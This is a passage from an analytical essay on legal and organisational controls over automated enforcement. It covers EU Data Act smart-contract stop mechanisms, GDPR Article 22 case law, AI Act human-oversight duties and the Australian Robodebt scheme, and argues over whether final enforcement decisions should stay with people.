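By 22 May 2026, a month after the news broke, UK Biobank had received 276 withdrawal requests and 158 people had confirmed that they wanted to leave. It had been writing to about 425,000 participants, so roughly one in 2,700 left. Earlier press reports about insurers' use of the data had led to 31 withdrawals, and reports about researchers in China had led to 166.

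The few participants who left may have been outnumbered because most still trusted UK Biobank, or because most cared more about the research than about the breach. Losing 158 people would hardly affect the value of the data, so departures on this scale put little pressure on the managers. The press, the government and the health bodies that supply the records probably had more influence, since they could damage UK Biobank's reputation or cut off its data.

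Leaving a cooperative is also a poor remedy, because a member who leaves can stop future research on her data but cannot recall copies already exported. A cooperative could give its members more power by letting them act together before the data is exported. For example, it could let a few hundred members suspend a recipient's access until the whole membership votes.

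## European law on stopping automation and on human intervention

European law creates some powers over automated systems that do not depend on an organisation's own rules, unlike the power of a cooperative's members to suspend a recipient's access. Different people hold these powers. The Data Act concerns the parties to a data-sharing agreement and the firms that supply their software. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects the person a decision affects. The AI Act concerns the staff who oversee certain AI systems.

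The head of sales at the hearing-aid company gets her authority to override its agent from the company. None of these laws gives her that right just because she owns the sales table. They can, however, require the company to have a working way to stop the agent, or to give a patient or an analyst a review by someone who can change the outcome.

### Interrupting a smart contract

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2854* (2023), known as the Data Act, defines a smart contract as a program that automatically executes all or part of an agreement and keeps an ordered, tamper-evident record. For example, a program that sends the company's customs broker a certificate each time a shipment leaves, and keeps such a record of every transfer, could be a smart contract. The program doesn't have to run on a blockchain.

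Article 36, which has applied since September 2025, covers smart contracts that execute agreements to make data available. The vendor must ensure that "a mechanism exists to terminate the continued execution of transactions" (quoted in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter VIII*). The program also needs internal functions that can reset, stop or interrupt it, particularly to prevent later accidental executions. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's summary, *smart contract*, also lists requirements for resistance to manipulation, access control and archiving. After a stop, the archive can help the company find out which certificates the broker already has.

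If there is no vendor, the duty falls on whoever deploys smart contracts for others as a business. Recital 104, which DATUREX reproduces, excludes vendors that develop them in-house only for internal use. Article 36 therefore does not apply to the agent that suspended the forty analysts, which was not carrying out an agreement with another firm. An agent that sends data to a business partner, or a dataspace connector, could come under Article 36 if the surrounding software executes the agreement and keeps the required record.

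Article 36 requires a stop mechanism but does not specify who may use it. Recital 104 adds that interruption "implies mutual consent by the parties to the data sharing agreement", which could delay a stop. If the program is exposing the clinics' name on 30 certificates a day and the broker takes two days to agree, another 60 certificates go out.

However, recitals guide how a law is interpreted but are not binding like its articles, as Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) points out. The parties could also consent in advance, for example by agreeing that either side may interrupt the program alone for up to seven days, but that only both sides together, or a court, may end it permanently. An interruption would then be an interim measure, and neither side could use it to escape a deal it regretted.

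The blockchain industry objected strongly while legislators were negotiating the law. cryptonewz's *EU Smart Contract Regulations Included in Council's Data Act Draft* (2023) reports concern that most smart contracts could not comply, and cryptonewz's *EU's Controversial Smart Contract Kill-Switch Rules Finalized by Negotiators* (2023) describes complaints that the scope was vague. On a public blockchain, often nobody can halt a program after its release, and many people use such programs because no party can back out. A stop function also lets anyone who steals its key freeze other people's transactions.

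These drawbacks matter for a public ledger that nobody owns, but much less when two companies exchange certificates, because each company can already switch off its own server.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 36 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws. Taylor Wessing describes the change as removing the smart-contract requirements altogether. *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, by the law firm Kennedys, describes it as replacing the compliance duty with a link to harmonised technical standards. Kennedys expects legislators to adopt it.

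EU lawmakers have not yet removed Article 36, and it still applies until the Council and the European Parliament pass a final text. The AI part of the package is already law, but the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the Council agreed its position on the data and privacy part only on 21 October 2026. Negotiations begin once Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. If the final text removes Article 36, the power to interrupt a data-sharing program will depend on the contract and the software, so the company would be wise to write that power into its agreements now.

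### Whom Article 22 protects

Article 22 of the GDPR gives data subjects, the people the data describes, "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing". The right covers decisions that have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way.

Article 22 doesn't cover most actions by a data-governance agent. Masking a column changes nobody's legal position, and suspending an analyst's access for two hours probably doesn't affect her significantly. The European regulators' guidelines treat a prolonged or permanent effect as one sign of significance. Ending her access permanently might be significant if she loses her job as a result. Article 22 could also protect a patient if the agent deleted the only hearing test she could use to support an insurance claim.

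Three exceptions allow an organisation to make a solely automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must offer at least "the right to obtain human intervention on the part of the controller", which is the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. It must also let the person give their point of view and contest the decision.

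Even if one of the exceptions applies, the decision may not rest on health data, such as diagnoses or hearing-test results, unless the patient has explicitly consented or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. In both cases, suitable safeguards must also protect the patient.

Human intervention under these exceptions usually comes after the decision. If the agent has wrongly refused a patient an instalment plan, a member of staff can grant it the next day, but intervention is little use once the agent has sent her diagnosis to an insurer. The data owner's veto over releases therefore remains necessary even in a company that answers every Article 22 request promptly.

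### When a score is the decision

Article 22 can apply even when the software's assessment is separate from the final decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sends the scores to lenders. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the weight it gave each factor, claiming this was a trade secret. It also argued that the lenders made the decisions.

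The Court of Justice of the EU rejected that argument in December 2023. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

The Court was also concerned that counting only the lender's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the score under the rules on automated decisions, and the lender wouldn't know enough to explain it. The Court described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it protects people even if they don't object.

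In February 2025 the Court clarified the right to an explanation in a case about an Austrian woman who could not get a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. It held that a person is entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the controller actually applied to their data, and that handing over a complex formula would not be enough.

The SCHUFA judgment sets no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment rejected the model's advice far more often than the German banks did. A high rate of agreement wouldn't by itself prove strong reliance, for the same reason that a high approval rate doesn't prove rubber-stamping.

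The SCHUFA judgment could matter to firms that sell risk scores about employees. Suppose a vendor uses companies' access logs to score how likely each employee is to leak data, and its customers dismiss nearly everyone above a certain score. By the court's reasoning, the vendor may be making the decision and may owe those employees an explanation. This depends on whether the vendor is a controller. If it only runs the software on each employer's instructions, the employer is normally responsible.

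### Uber's fraud reviewers

A company can also fall under Article 22 when its staff review each case but add nothing to the software's result. Uber's software flagged several drivers in Britain and Portugal for suspected fraud, and Uber deactivated their accounts. Uber told the Amsterdam courts that the flags only started an investigation by a specialist risk team, and that two employees had to agree before a driver lost access. The district court accepted this account in 2021.

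In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal did not accept Uber's account of its human review. Uber had not shown what its reviewers did in these cases, or what qualifications and knowledge they had. It had not heard the drivers before deactivating their accounts, and its messages gave only general reasons, such as the use of software to manipulate the app. The court found the human involvement little more than symbolic. It held that Article 22 applied and ordered Uber to explain the decisions, despite Uber's objection that this would reveal trade secrets.

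The judgment was based largely on Uber's failure to prove that its reviewers had studied the evidence carefully, though they may have done so. The rule requiring two employees to agree didn't help, because Uber couldn't show that either employee had assessed the case.

The European regulators' guidelines similarly require a reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data. The Dutch data protection authority's consultation document, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), likewise equates a solely automated decision with one that lacks meaningful human intervention.

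If a manager at the hearing-aid company sees only "risk score 97: end access?" for the analyst who copied several hundred patients' notes, and clicks "yes", the company is in much the same position as Uber. The manager needs to see which files the analyst copied and where she sent them, and to ask her why, since she might have been returning a clinic's own records at its request. Her access can stay suspended in the meantime. The company should then record what he checked, what she told him and why he made his decision.

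A regulator may also have fined Uber over automated decisions. A picture caption in Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, attributes an €825 million fine on the company to Article 22, but anyone relying on that figure should check it against the regulator's decision.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The Commission's proposal would rewrite Article 22 to list when solely automated decisions are allowed. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objects that this moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The new structure could influence how courts resolve doubtful cases, but its direct effect would be smaller, because the same three exceptions would remain and automated decisions outside them would still be unlawful.

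The proposed change to the contract exception matters more in practice. Suppose the hearing-aid company's software decides within a second whether a customer may pay for a €3,000 device in instalments, and a member of staff could do the same by the next morning. Under the current text, a regulator could argue that automation isn't necessary for the contract. The Commission's proposal would allow the automated decision "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means".

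The national governments, which negotiate in the Council, have been more cautious about the structure. Their first compromise text left the structure unchanged, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A later draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a REGULATION OF THE EUROPEAN PARLIAMENT AND OF THE COUNCIL* (2026) of 22 June, appears to restore the wording of a right. It also keeps the Commission's point about contracts, at least in a recital, and adds that a company should choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods.

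MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) describes a joint draft report from two Parliament committees that largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions. The Commission's proposal and the Council's June draft both keep the right to human intervention after a decision. The main dispute is over how easily a company may automate the decision itself, and the current Article 22 applies until the institutions settle it.

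### The British test

The United Kingdom has already loosened its version of the rule through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaces Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles. They treat a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone.

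This test resembles the Amsterdam court's, but failing it has different consequences. In the EU, a significant decision without meaningful human involvement is unlawful unless an exception applies. In the UK, such a decision is generally allowed if the organisation has another legal basis for processing the data and provides safeguards. The organisation must tell the person about the decision, let them comment on and contest it, and let them obtain human intervention.

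The UK keeps a stricter rule for decisions based even partly on health data or other sensitive data. A British branch of the hearing-aid company could let software refuse a customer an instalment plan because of her payment history, provided the branch offered the safeguards. If the software also used her hearing-test results, the branch would need her explicit consent or a qualifying legal ground.

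Ministers can also make regulations that specify when human involvement counts as meaningful. These could give companies more certainty than waiting for court cases. They could also do harm if ministers accepted something easy to document, such as a second signature, without requiring the reviewer to examine the evidence.

### The power to override and stop a high-risk system

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to oversight must be able to decide not to use the system, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. They must also be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

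Stopping in a safe state can be harder than stopping quickly. For example, an agent moving hearing tests to a new archive might delete each original before writing the copy. If someone stops it between those two steps, one patient's test is lost. The provider could make the agent write and check each copy before deleting the original, so that at least one version of every test remains whenever the agent is stopped.

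Article 14 requires controls that are appropriate and proportionate to the risk, but it doesn't require a person to approve each action beforehand. A provider might therefore satisfy it with monitoring and a good stop button. Reversing an output may achieve little if the agent has already acted on it.

The Act requires a form of dual approval for one kind of system, which identifies people remotely from biometric data such as faces. The organisation using the system generally may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Some police, border and asylum uses are exempt from this rule.

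Article 14 also requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. This is a fairly weak safeguard, judging by how little the Joint Research Centre's warning about discrimination helped.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employee who would be disciplined for pressing a stop button has no real authority. The Act doesn't set a maximum number of cases per reviewer or a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

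### When a data-governance agent is high-risk

Most agents that label columns, mask values or delete expired files will probably not be high-risk under the AI Act. The Act's high-risk list covers particular uses, including some in employment, education, credit, public benefits, biometrics and critical infrastructure. AI in certain regulated products can also be high-risk. The power to delete an entire database doesn't make an agent high-risk, even though such a deletion may be the main danger to the company.

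An agent's status can change with its purpose. The employment category includes systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour, or to make decisions about ending their contracts. The hearing-aid company's agent probably falls outside that category if it only checks whether the sales table contains diagnoses, but it probably falls within it if the company uses it to score each analyst's downloads and decide whom to investigate or dismiss.

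Likewise, an agent that checks a benefits office's records for inconsistencies falls under the list if it decides who loses a benefit, but it may qualify for an exemption for narrow procedural tasks if it only tidies addresses for staff. The exemption doesn't cover listed systems that profile people, so describing the scoring of analysts as "preparatory" wouldn't avoid the rules.

A company that changes an agent's purpose may also take on more duties under the Act. For example, if a company buys a labelling agent and adapts it to score employees, the company can count as the provider of a high-risk system. It would then be responsible for meeting the design requirements as well as for assigning someone to watch the agent.

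These duties are not yet in effect. The AI part of the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, six days before most of them would have applied. Clubic's *On a l'impression que la Commission écoute davantage* gives the new dates as December 2027 and August 2028. The first (2 December) is for the listed uses, including employment, and the second (2 August) is for AI in regulated products.

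The GDPR still applies during the delay. If the hearing-aid company dismisses an analyst tomorrow because of an agent's score, Article 22 covers the dismissal, although the analyst's manager may have no legal right to a stop button until the end of 2027.

Shopping agents may get separate rules. William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) describes a November 2026 proposal that would let consumers choose whether to confirm all, some or none of the contracts an agent makes for them.

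### What the overseer needs

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, so its advice on oversight doesn't bind private companies. The advice is still useful because it addresses working conditions that the statutes mostly leave open. The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) covers human oversight of automated decisions in general, including systems outside the AI Act's high-risk list.

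According to the summary in Fox Rothschild's *effective human oversight of automated decision making systems* (2025), operators need the power to override the system, enough independence to use it without fear of repercussions, the information behind a decision, and a clear interface. At the hearing-aid company, a steward whose bonus depends on finishing a marketing campaign has a financial reason not to stop the agent that prepares the campaign's customer list. The company could give someone outside sales the power to stop it.

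The EDPS also warns against assuming that systems reliably hand over control in unusual situations. Fox Rothschild's *12 myths about automated decision making systems per the edps* (2025) explains that most cannot accurately detect their own limits, which is another reason to set escalation triggers in the enforcement point. Another myth on the list is that a decision isn't automated if a human supervises it, which was essentially Uber's mistake.

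In May 2026 the EDPS followed the paper with a checklist (EDPS, 2026). It recommends formal, robust and fail-safe oversight where processing is likely to create a high risk for people, and accepts lighter arrangements elsewhere. DLA Piper considers the checklist useful well beyond the EU institutions. At the hearing-aid company, the checklist would support spending more of the reviewers' time on releases of diagnoses than on the spelling of column names.

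Levitina (2024) argues in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* that both laws fall short on the quality of oversight and on how overseers fit into an organisation's governance. This seems fair. In the Uber case, the court filled part of the gap by examining what reviewers did, but only after drivers had lost their work and spent years in litigation. A company that wants to know sooner whether its reviewers are effective has to test them itself.

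### Who holds each right

Articles 36 and 14 place duties on suppliers and organisations, so the people who benefit from these duties may have no direct claim in court. The table shows who can use each power and who must make it possible.

| Law | Who can use it | Who must provide or respect it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Act, Article 36: interrupt or end a smart contract | The parties to the data-sharing agreement, on the terms they have agreed | The vendor, or a business that deploys the smart contract for others | While the smart contract is running |
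| GDPR, Article 22(1): not be subject to a solely automated decision | The person the decision affects | The controller | Before the decision, unless an exception applies |
| GDPR, Article 22(3): obtain human intervention and contest the decision | The person the decision affects, if the controller relies on a contract or consent | The controller | Usually after the decision |
| UK GDPR, Article 22C: obtain human intervention and contest the decision | The person the decision affects | The controller | After a significant, solely automated decision |
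| AI Act, Article 14: disregard, override, reverse or stop | The people the organisation assigns to oversee a high-risk system | The provider, through the design; the organisation using the system, by giving them authority and support | While the system is in use, from 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products |

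## Should final enforcement stay with people?

European law lets organisations automate some significant decisions about people, provided a person can intervene afterwards. An organisation must still choose whether to use that permission or reserve final enforcement for its staff.

The argument for reserving final enforcement for people is fairly narrow. An agent may detect a possible breach and impose an interim measure, but a person with authority over the matter should decide whether there was a breach and what the consequence should be. At the hearing-aid company, the agent may detect that an analyst has sent several hundred patients' notes to a marketing firm and suspend her access within seconds. A manager then decides whether she broke the rules and whether she loses her access permanently.

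Keeping final enforcement with people doesn't require a person to approve every block, because an enforcement point that refuses a transfer to an unlisted address makes no finding about anyone. But a manager's signature isn't enough if the agent has already determined what an analyst sent and to whom, and the manager can't check those findings. The manager is then choosing only the penalty. The Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* counts software that automates part of the fact-finding as a form of automated decision-making.

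### Reasons for leaving the decision to a person

Accountability is one argument for leaving final enforcement to people, but it doesn't require a person to make each decision. Whoever ends a person's access or destroys records should have to explain why, and should face consequences if the decision was wrong. Nobody can discipline or sue software, but a director could answer for an agent's decisions without making any of them, as a factory owner answers for a machine without operating it. UNSW Allens Hub (2023), an Australian centre for technology law, asks that the record show which department or agency made an automated decision, and that the burden of proof fall on that body. A company could meet both demands without a human decision in each case. The case for requiring one also depends on people taking more care over decisions they sign themselves. The evidence on approval prompts gives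 some reason to doubt that they do when they sign a lot of them.

Another argument for leaving final enforcement with people is that the agent may lack the authority. The company gave authority over the sales table to the head of sales, and if her appointment doesn't let her delegate final decisions to software, the agent has no right to make them. That is correct under her current appointment, but the board could change it. The argument is stronger where an outside law or a trust deed fixes who decides, as it does for trustees.

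Rules also need judgement in unforeseen cases. Suppose the company ends the access of anyone who emails patient records to a private address. During a network failure, an analyst emails herself the list of people with overheating hearing aids so that she can phone them from home. She broke the rule, but a sensible manager would see that the rule exists to protect patients and that she was protecting them. This argument for human enforcement is strongest when the alternative is software with fixed rules. A language model can read her explanation and compare it with the rule's purpose, and might do it well. The argument therefore depends heavily on how often models and managers get such cases right, which the experiments on coding agents and job applicants did not test.

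The analyst also needs someone who can hear her objection and change the result. An agent could do this in principle, but it is a poor judge of complaints about itself. An opinion piece in The New Daily (2026) claims that when people challenge certain automated decisions by the Australian government, even a tribunal can only order another assessment by the same system. A second assessment might help if the first used the wrong facts, but if the rule itself is wrong, the system will presumably give the same answer.

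The last argument is that a single system can repeat the same error in every decision. Suppose an organisation makes 10,000 enforcement decisions a year, and its managers independently get 2% of them wrong. About 200 decisions will be wrong, and the number will hardly ever exceed 250. If one system makes all the decisions instead, and has a 2% chance of containing a fault that makes every one of them wrong, the average is still 200, but all 10,000 could be wrong at once. A shared fault is easier to correct once someone finds it, because one repair fixes every later case. Managers who follow the same bad instruction will also all make the same mistake, so human decisions protect against repeated errors only if the people making them are free to disagree.

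### What Robodebt automated

Australia tried something close to automated final enforcement between 2015 and 2019, in a welfare programme that became known as Robodebt. The case is relevant because the same system detected suspected overpayments and then decided most of those cases. It provides little evidence of how well an AI agent would judge, because the software followed fixed rules and used no language model.

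A Royal Commission investigated the Robodebt scheme and reported in July 2023. barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces much of its overview, which describes how the Department of Human Services compared the income welfare recipients had declared with what their employers had told the tax office. The department had matched these records for years, but the scheme changed what happened after the software found a discrepancy.

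| Step | Earlier reviews | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing cases | About 20,000 files a year, those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment | 866,857 possible overpayments from the first three financial years alone |
| Finding evidence | An officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, required pay details from the employer | The recipient had to go online and explain the discrepancy, sometimes for work done five years earlier |
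| If the evidence was missing | Officers averaged income in limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement | The software averaged it automatically |
| Raising a debt | A possible result of the officer's review | Automatic, possibly with a 10% penalty |

Averaging divided the employer's income figure evenly across the fortnights in the period the employer had named, often the whole tax year, but the law based benefits on what a person actually earned in each fortnight. In a simplified example, three people each earned A$13,000 in a year and received benefits for half of it, 13 fortnights. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$300 a fortnight, and none of the three declared any income while on benefits.

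| When the person earned the money | Real overpayment | Overpayment by averaging |
|---|---|---|
| A$1,000 a fortnight, all before claiming | A$0 | A$1,300 |
| A$500 every fortnight of the year | A$1,300 | A$1,300 |
| A$1,000 a fortnight, all while claiming | A$4,550 | A$1,300 |

The first person did nothing wrong but is billed A$1,300, or A$1,430 with the penalty. The third is billed too little. Averaging is accurate only for the person with steady earnings, which many people on benefits don't have. An expert who reported to the Commission explains in Austaxpolicy that students are especially likely to be misjudged because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

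A recipient could correct the figure, but pilots in 2015 had shown that only about 40% of people made contact. Some letters went to old addresses, and the department left out a phone number for the compliance division so that people would have to respond online. If people did not respond, the software spread the yearly total evenly over the year. It did the same if they logged in and confirmed the total, without warning them that it would.

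By 27 January 2017, about four months after the full launch, 99,404 people had debts based on income averaging, 76% of those who had gone through the online system. In November 2019 the government stopped raising debts based on averaged income alone. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of nearly A$2,000 each. The Commission puts the debts written off at A$1.751 billion. The two sums probably shouldn't be added together, because *Accountability and justice*, an earlier document, puts the total debts raised at A$1.73 billion, including almost A$752 million that people had repaid. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) says the measure cost the government A$565 million, when it was supposed to save more than a billion.

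### The rule or the software

Automation was only partly to blame. CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal* quotes the Commission as calling the removal of the human element "a key factor in the harm it did". But officials had approved averaging, and the debts would have been wrong even if people had calculated them. In 2015 the department ran a manual version in which staff handled the cases but still relied on the employer's figure if the recipient didn't reply, so an officer following that instruction would have sent the first person in the table the same bill.

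If the department had kept the software but obeyed the law, the software would have flagged the discrepancy and an officer would have looked for payslips, so almost none of the debts based on averaged income would have existed. Some errors would have remained, because the system sometimes deleted income that people had declared, or counted earnings twice when an employer's name didn't match.

If the department had instead kept the unlawful rule but returned to the earlier pace of 20,000 reviews a year, 99,404 debts would have taken about five years. The harm to each person would have been similar, but far fewer people would have suffered it before somebody objected. Officers who spoke to recipients might also have objected. The total harm was roughly the number of cases multiplied by the error in each, so it makes no sense to attribute a percentage of it to automation.

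People with authority did make the important decision, which is awkward for the claim about final enforcement. The Department of Social Services' own lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might not fit the legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet didn't mention averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would not change.

People also made correct final decisions in individual cases, but these didn't stop the scheme. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal set debts aside because averaging income alone could not prove an overpayment. The department followed each order but kept averaging everyone else's income. It could do so quietly because the tribunal didn't publish first-tier decisions. When one woman went to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt to zero instead of defending the method.

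Having a person decide each case therefore isn't enough if the rule itself is wrong. If a manager at the hearing-aid company finds that the agent's definition of a breach is wrong, the company should stop using it and review the case of everyone it has affected. This resembles Akhtar and Freeman's proposal to flag every label that relied on a bad precedent. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended the more modest step of publishing first-instance tribunal decisions that involve significant points of law.

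### Oversight as an excuse for a bad system

Ben Green thinks relying on human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that require it and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them. The policies then legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can justify adopting a bad algorithm by saying that a person will catch its errors. The hearing-aid company could make the same mistake by buying an agent that often accuses innocent people and relying on the manager who signs each dismissal to catch the false accusations.

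The Commonwealth Ombudsman's oversight of Robodebt unintentionally helped ministers defend the scheme. When he investigated it and asked about its legality, officials gave him a favourable internal opinion and, when he pressed them, an untrue explanation of the unfavourable one from 2014. His April 2017 report found that the system raised accurate debts from the information available, and ministers then used the report as proof that the scheme was lawful. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) quotes the Commission's preface, which calls the ineffectiveness of the Ombudsman, the tribunal and two other bodies "disheartening".

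Green would require an agency to show, before it starts, why an algorithm is appropriate and to produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would review both. This might have stopped Robodebt, since the legal problem was visible on paper in 2014. But an internal review did warn at least one of the people who approved the scheme. In February 2015 the social services minister signed a document stating that the scheme would need new legislation, but the proposal that went to Cabinet stated that it wouldn't. The Commission therefore recommended that budget proposals include any legal advice on whether they need new legislation, and that agencies make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. According to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*, the government accepted the recommendations at least in principle, though it promised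 only to consider a legal framework for automation.

A company can use both institutional review and human decisions. Green's argument is convincing against a company whose only safeguard is a manager's signature, but much less convincing against one that tests the agent first and also has a manager decide.

### Blame without control

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, describes a different danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). She argues that the nearest human operator in a complex automated system can absorb the blame and protect the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. Much of the blame fell on the pilots, who suddenly had to fly a plane that normally flew itself after its speed sensors iced over and the autopilot disconnected.

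The manager who signs dismissals is in a similar position. If he gets forty cases a day with a one-line summary of each, he will eventually dismiss someone who did nothing wrong, and the company can then say he failed to follow the procedure. This undermines the argument from answerability, because he answers for an error that someone else made likely.

Recording what the manager saw, as Darapaneni and colleagues recommend, reduces the danger. The company should also record how long he had to decide, and hold whoever set his workload accountable for the result. He should be able to refuse to decide until he has the evidence, while the agent's suspension stays in place for a limited time.

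In Robodebt, official blame eventually reached senior people. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC)'s *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026), two of the six people referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in robodebt rollout* reports that one had misled officials during work on the Cabinet submission in 2015, eleven years earlier. The NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* says there was too little admissible evidence to refer either case to prosecutors. According to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*, the two face no clear consequence beyond damage to their reputations. Keeping people in charge makes it possible to hold someone responsible, but doesn't ensure that it happens.

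### Delay while data leaks

People can keep final enforcement while letting an agent suspend access immediately. Suppose an agent detects an analyst leaking records at two in the morning. If it had to wait for a manager's approval, the analyst could send several thousand more records before the manager woke up. This is a good reason not to require human approval for every protective step, but the decision to remove the analyst's access permanently can wait for a person.

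Keeping only final enforcement with people has a weakness, because an interim measure can do much of the damage of a final one. Robodebt's debts could be corrected, yet the government could take money out of people's current benefits or tax refunds, and some people first heard of their debt from a debt collector. The Commission recommended that staff should not start or continue recovering a debt that is under dispute unless the law expressly allows it.

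A deadline for the human decision helps if it comes with a fallback, like the one for the forty analysts. If nobody has decided after three working days, the patients' notes should stay closed, but the analyst should get the rest of her access back. Otherwise a manager who wants to get rid of her could keep her locked out by not answering. Some cases, such as a police investigation, will need more than three days, and a second person should then have to approve an extension and give a reason.

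### Inconsistent and self-interested decisions

People don't always decide fairly. The head of sales may forgive her best analyst for something that would get a repair technician's access revoked. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals overrode a fair model in favour of applicants they preferred. Software applies the same rule to everyone, and even the Robodebt report acknowledges that automation can improve consistency.

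However, consistency is valuable only if the rule is good, and Robodebt applied its averaging rule very consistently. The departments also had a self-interest in keeping the rule. They had promised savings, and admitting that averaging was unlawful meant giving them up. Replacing the people who decide individual cases with software doesn't remove this institutional self-interest, because the same institution chooses the rule.

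An independent appeal is a better answer to both problems. At the hearing-aid company, whoever decides the appeal shouldn't report to the head of sales, should see the evidence as well as the first decision, and should be able to find that the rule itself was wrong. UNSW Allens Hub gives factual errors and wrongly applied rules as examples of grounds for review, but the main objection to Robodebt was to the rule itself.

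The company could also publish how often appeals succeed, but such figures are easy to misread. Suppose an agent permanently closes 10,000 accounts in a year and is wrong about 500 of them. Only 20 of those 500 people appeal, along with ten whose accounts it rightly closed, and the appeal body decides all 30 cases correctly. It reverses 67% of the decisions it reviews but only 0.2% of all decisions. The agent's critics will quote the 67% and its vendor the 0.2%, although the true error rate is 5%.

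Few appeals may mean only that appealing is hard. Robodebt's notices didn't explain how the department had calculated the debt, so people had little idea what to dispute. In this example, a random check of 400 closures that nobody appealed would find about 19 errors, which is a much better guide to the true error rate than the number of appeals. The same check should cover decisions made by people, or the company won't know whether the agent is any worse than its managers.

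### The limits and cost of override

In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) doubt that people can effectively override agents at all. Agents can act faster than anyone can follow, sometimes in groups, and people have a limited understanding of how agents reach decisions. An automatic emergency switch works only if someone has specified its triggers in advance, which is often impossible for an agent in a new situation. A rollback needs a safe earlier state to return to, which may not exist after an irreversible action.

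They also find a gap in the EU's AI Act. The provider of a high-risk system may leave some oversight measures to the organisation using it, but in their reading the Act doesn't clearly require that organisation to carry out complex ones. The organisation has to follow the provider's instructions, so its oversight duties depend a good deal on how much those instructions cover.

Most of these limits apply to catching an agent mid-action, which nobody could have done in the nine seconds at PocketOS. They matter less for final enforcement, which is slow by nature. The manager can find out whether the analyst sent the notes without following the agent at machine speed.

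Gardhouse and colleagues' point about cost is harder to dismiss. Oversight can be so expensive that it defeats the purpose of using an agent that works on its own. The cost depends on the number of cases. If the company's agents report 60 suspected breaches a quarter and each takes a manager three hours, that is 180 hours, or a little over a third of a full-time job. Robodebt was sending 20,000 notices a week by late 2016, and spending three hours on each would have required about 1,600 full-time staff.

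It is at least as reasonable to conclude from that scale that the department was pursuing too many cases as that the decisions had to be automatic. Earlier reviews had covered only the largest discrepancies, and the Commission thought those reviews had probably already found most of the money. Having to pay for an officer's time forces an organisation to consider which breaches are worth pursuing. Automation didn't avoid the expense either, because the online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary staff to deal with enquiries.

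### Enforcement that may not need a person

Some enforcement is so minor that a human decision adds almost nothing. Suppose the hearing-aid company requires staff to give up access they no longer use, and its agent closes any account that has been idle for 90 days. An employee who still needs the account can restore it within a minute by clicking a link. A manager who reviewed 2,000 such closures a year would learn very little and have less time for the analyst's case.

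The agent can acceptably close the account because the employee can reverse it herself without proving anything, and because closing the account is not a finding about her conduct. A named person should still be responsible for the 90-day rule, and the agent should stop if it suddenly closes far more accounts than usual. If the link stopped working, or if getting the account back required a form and a week's wait, the company would need to reconsider letting the agent close accounts.

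Robodebt shows how easily an organisation can overestimate what is reversible. The government could refund a wrong debt, but a refund in 2020 couldn't undo what had already happened. People had received demands for thousands of dollars around Christmas, and by early 2017 the press had reported a young man's suicide. An organisation has to judge the stakes by what happens to the person who receives the notice.

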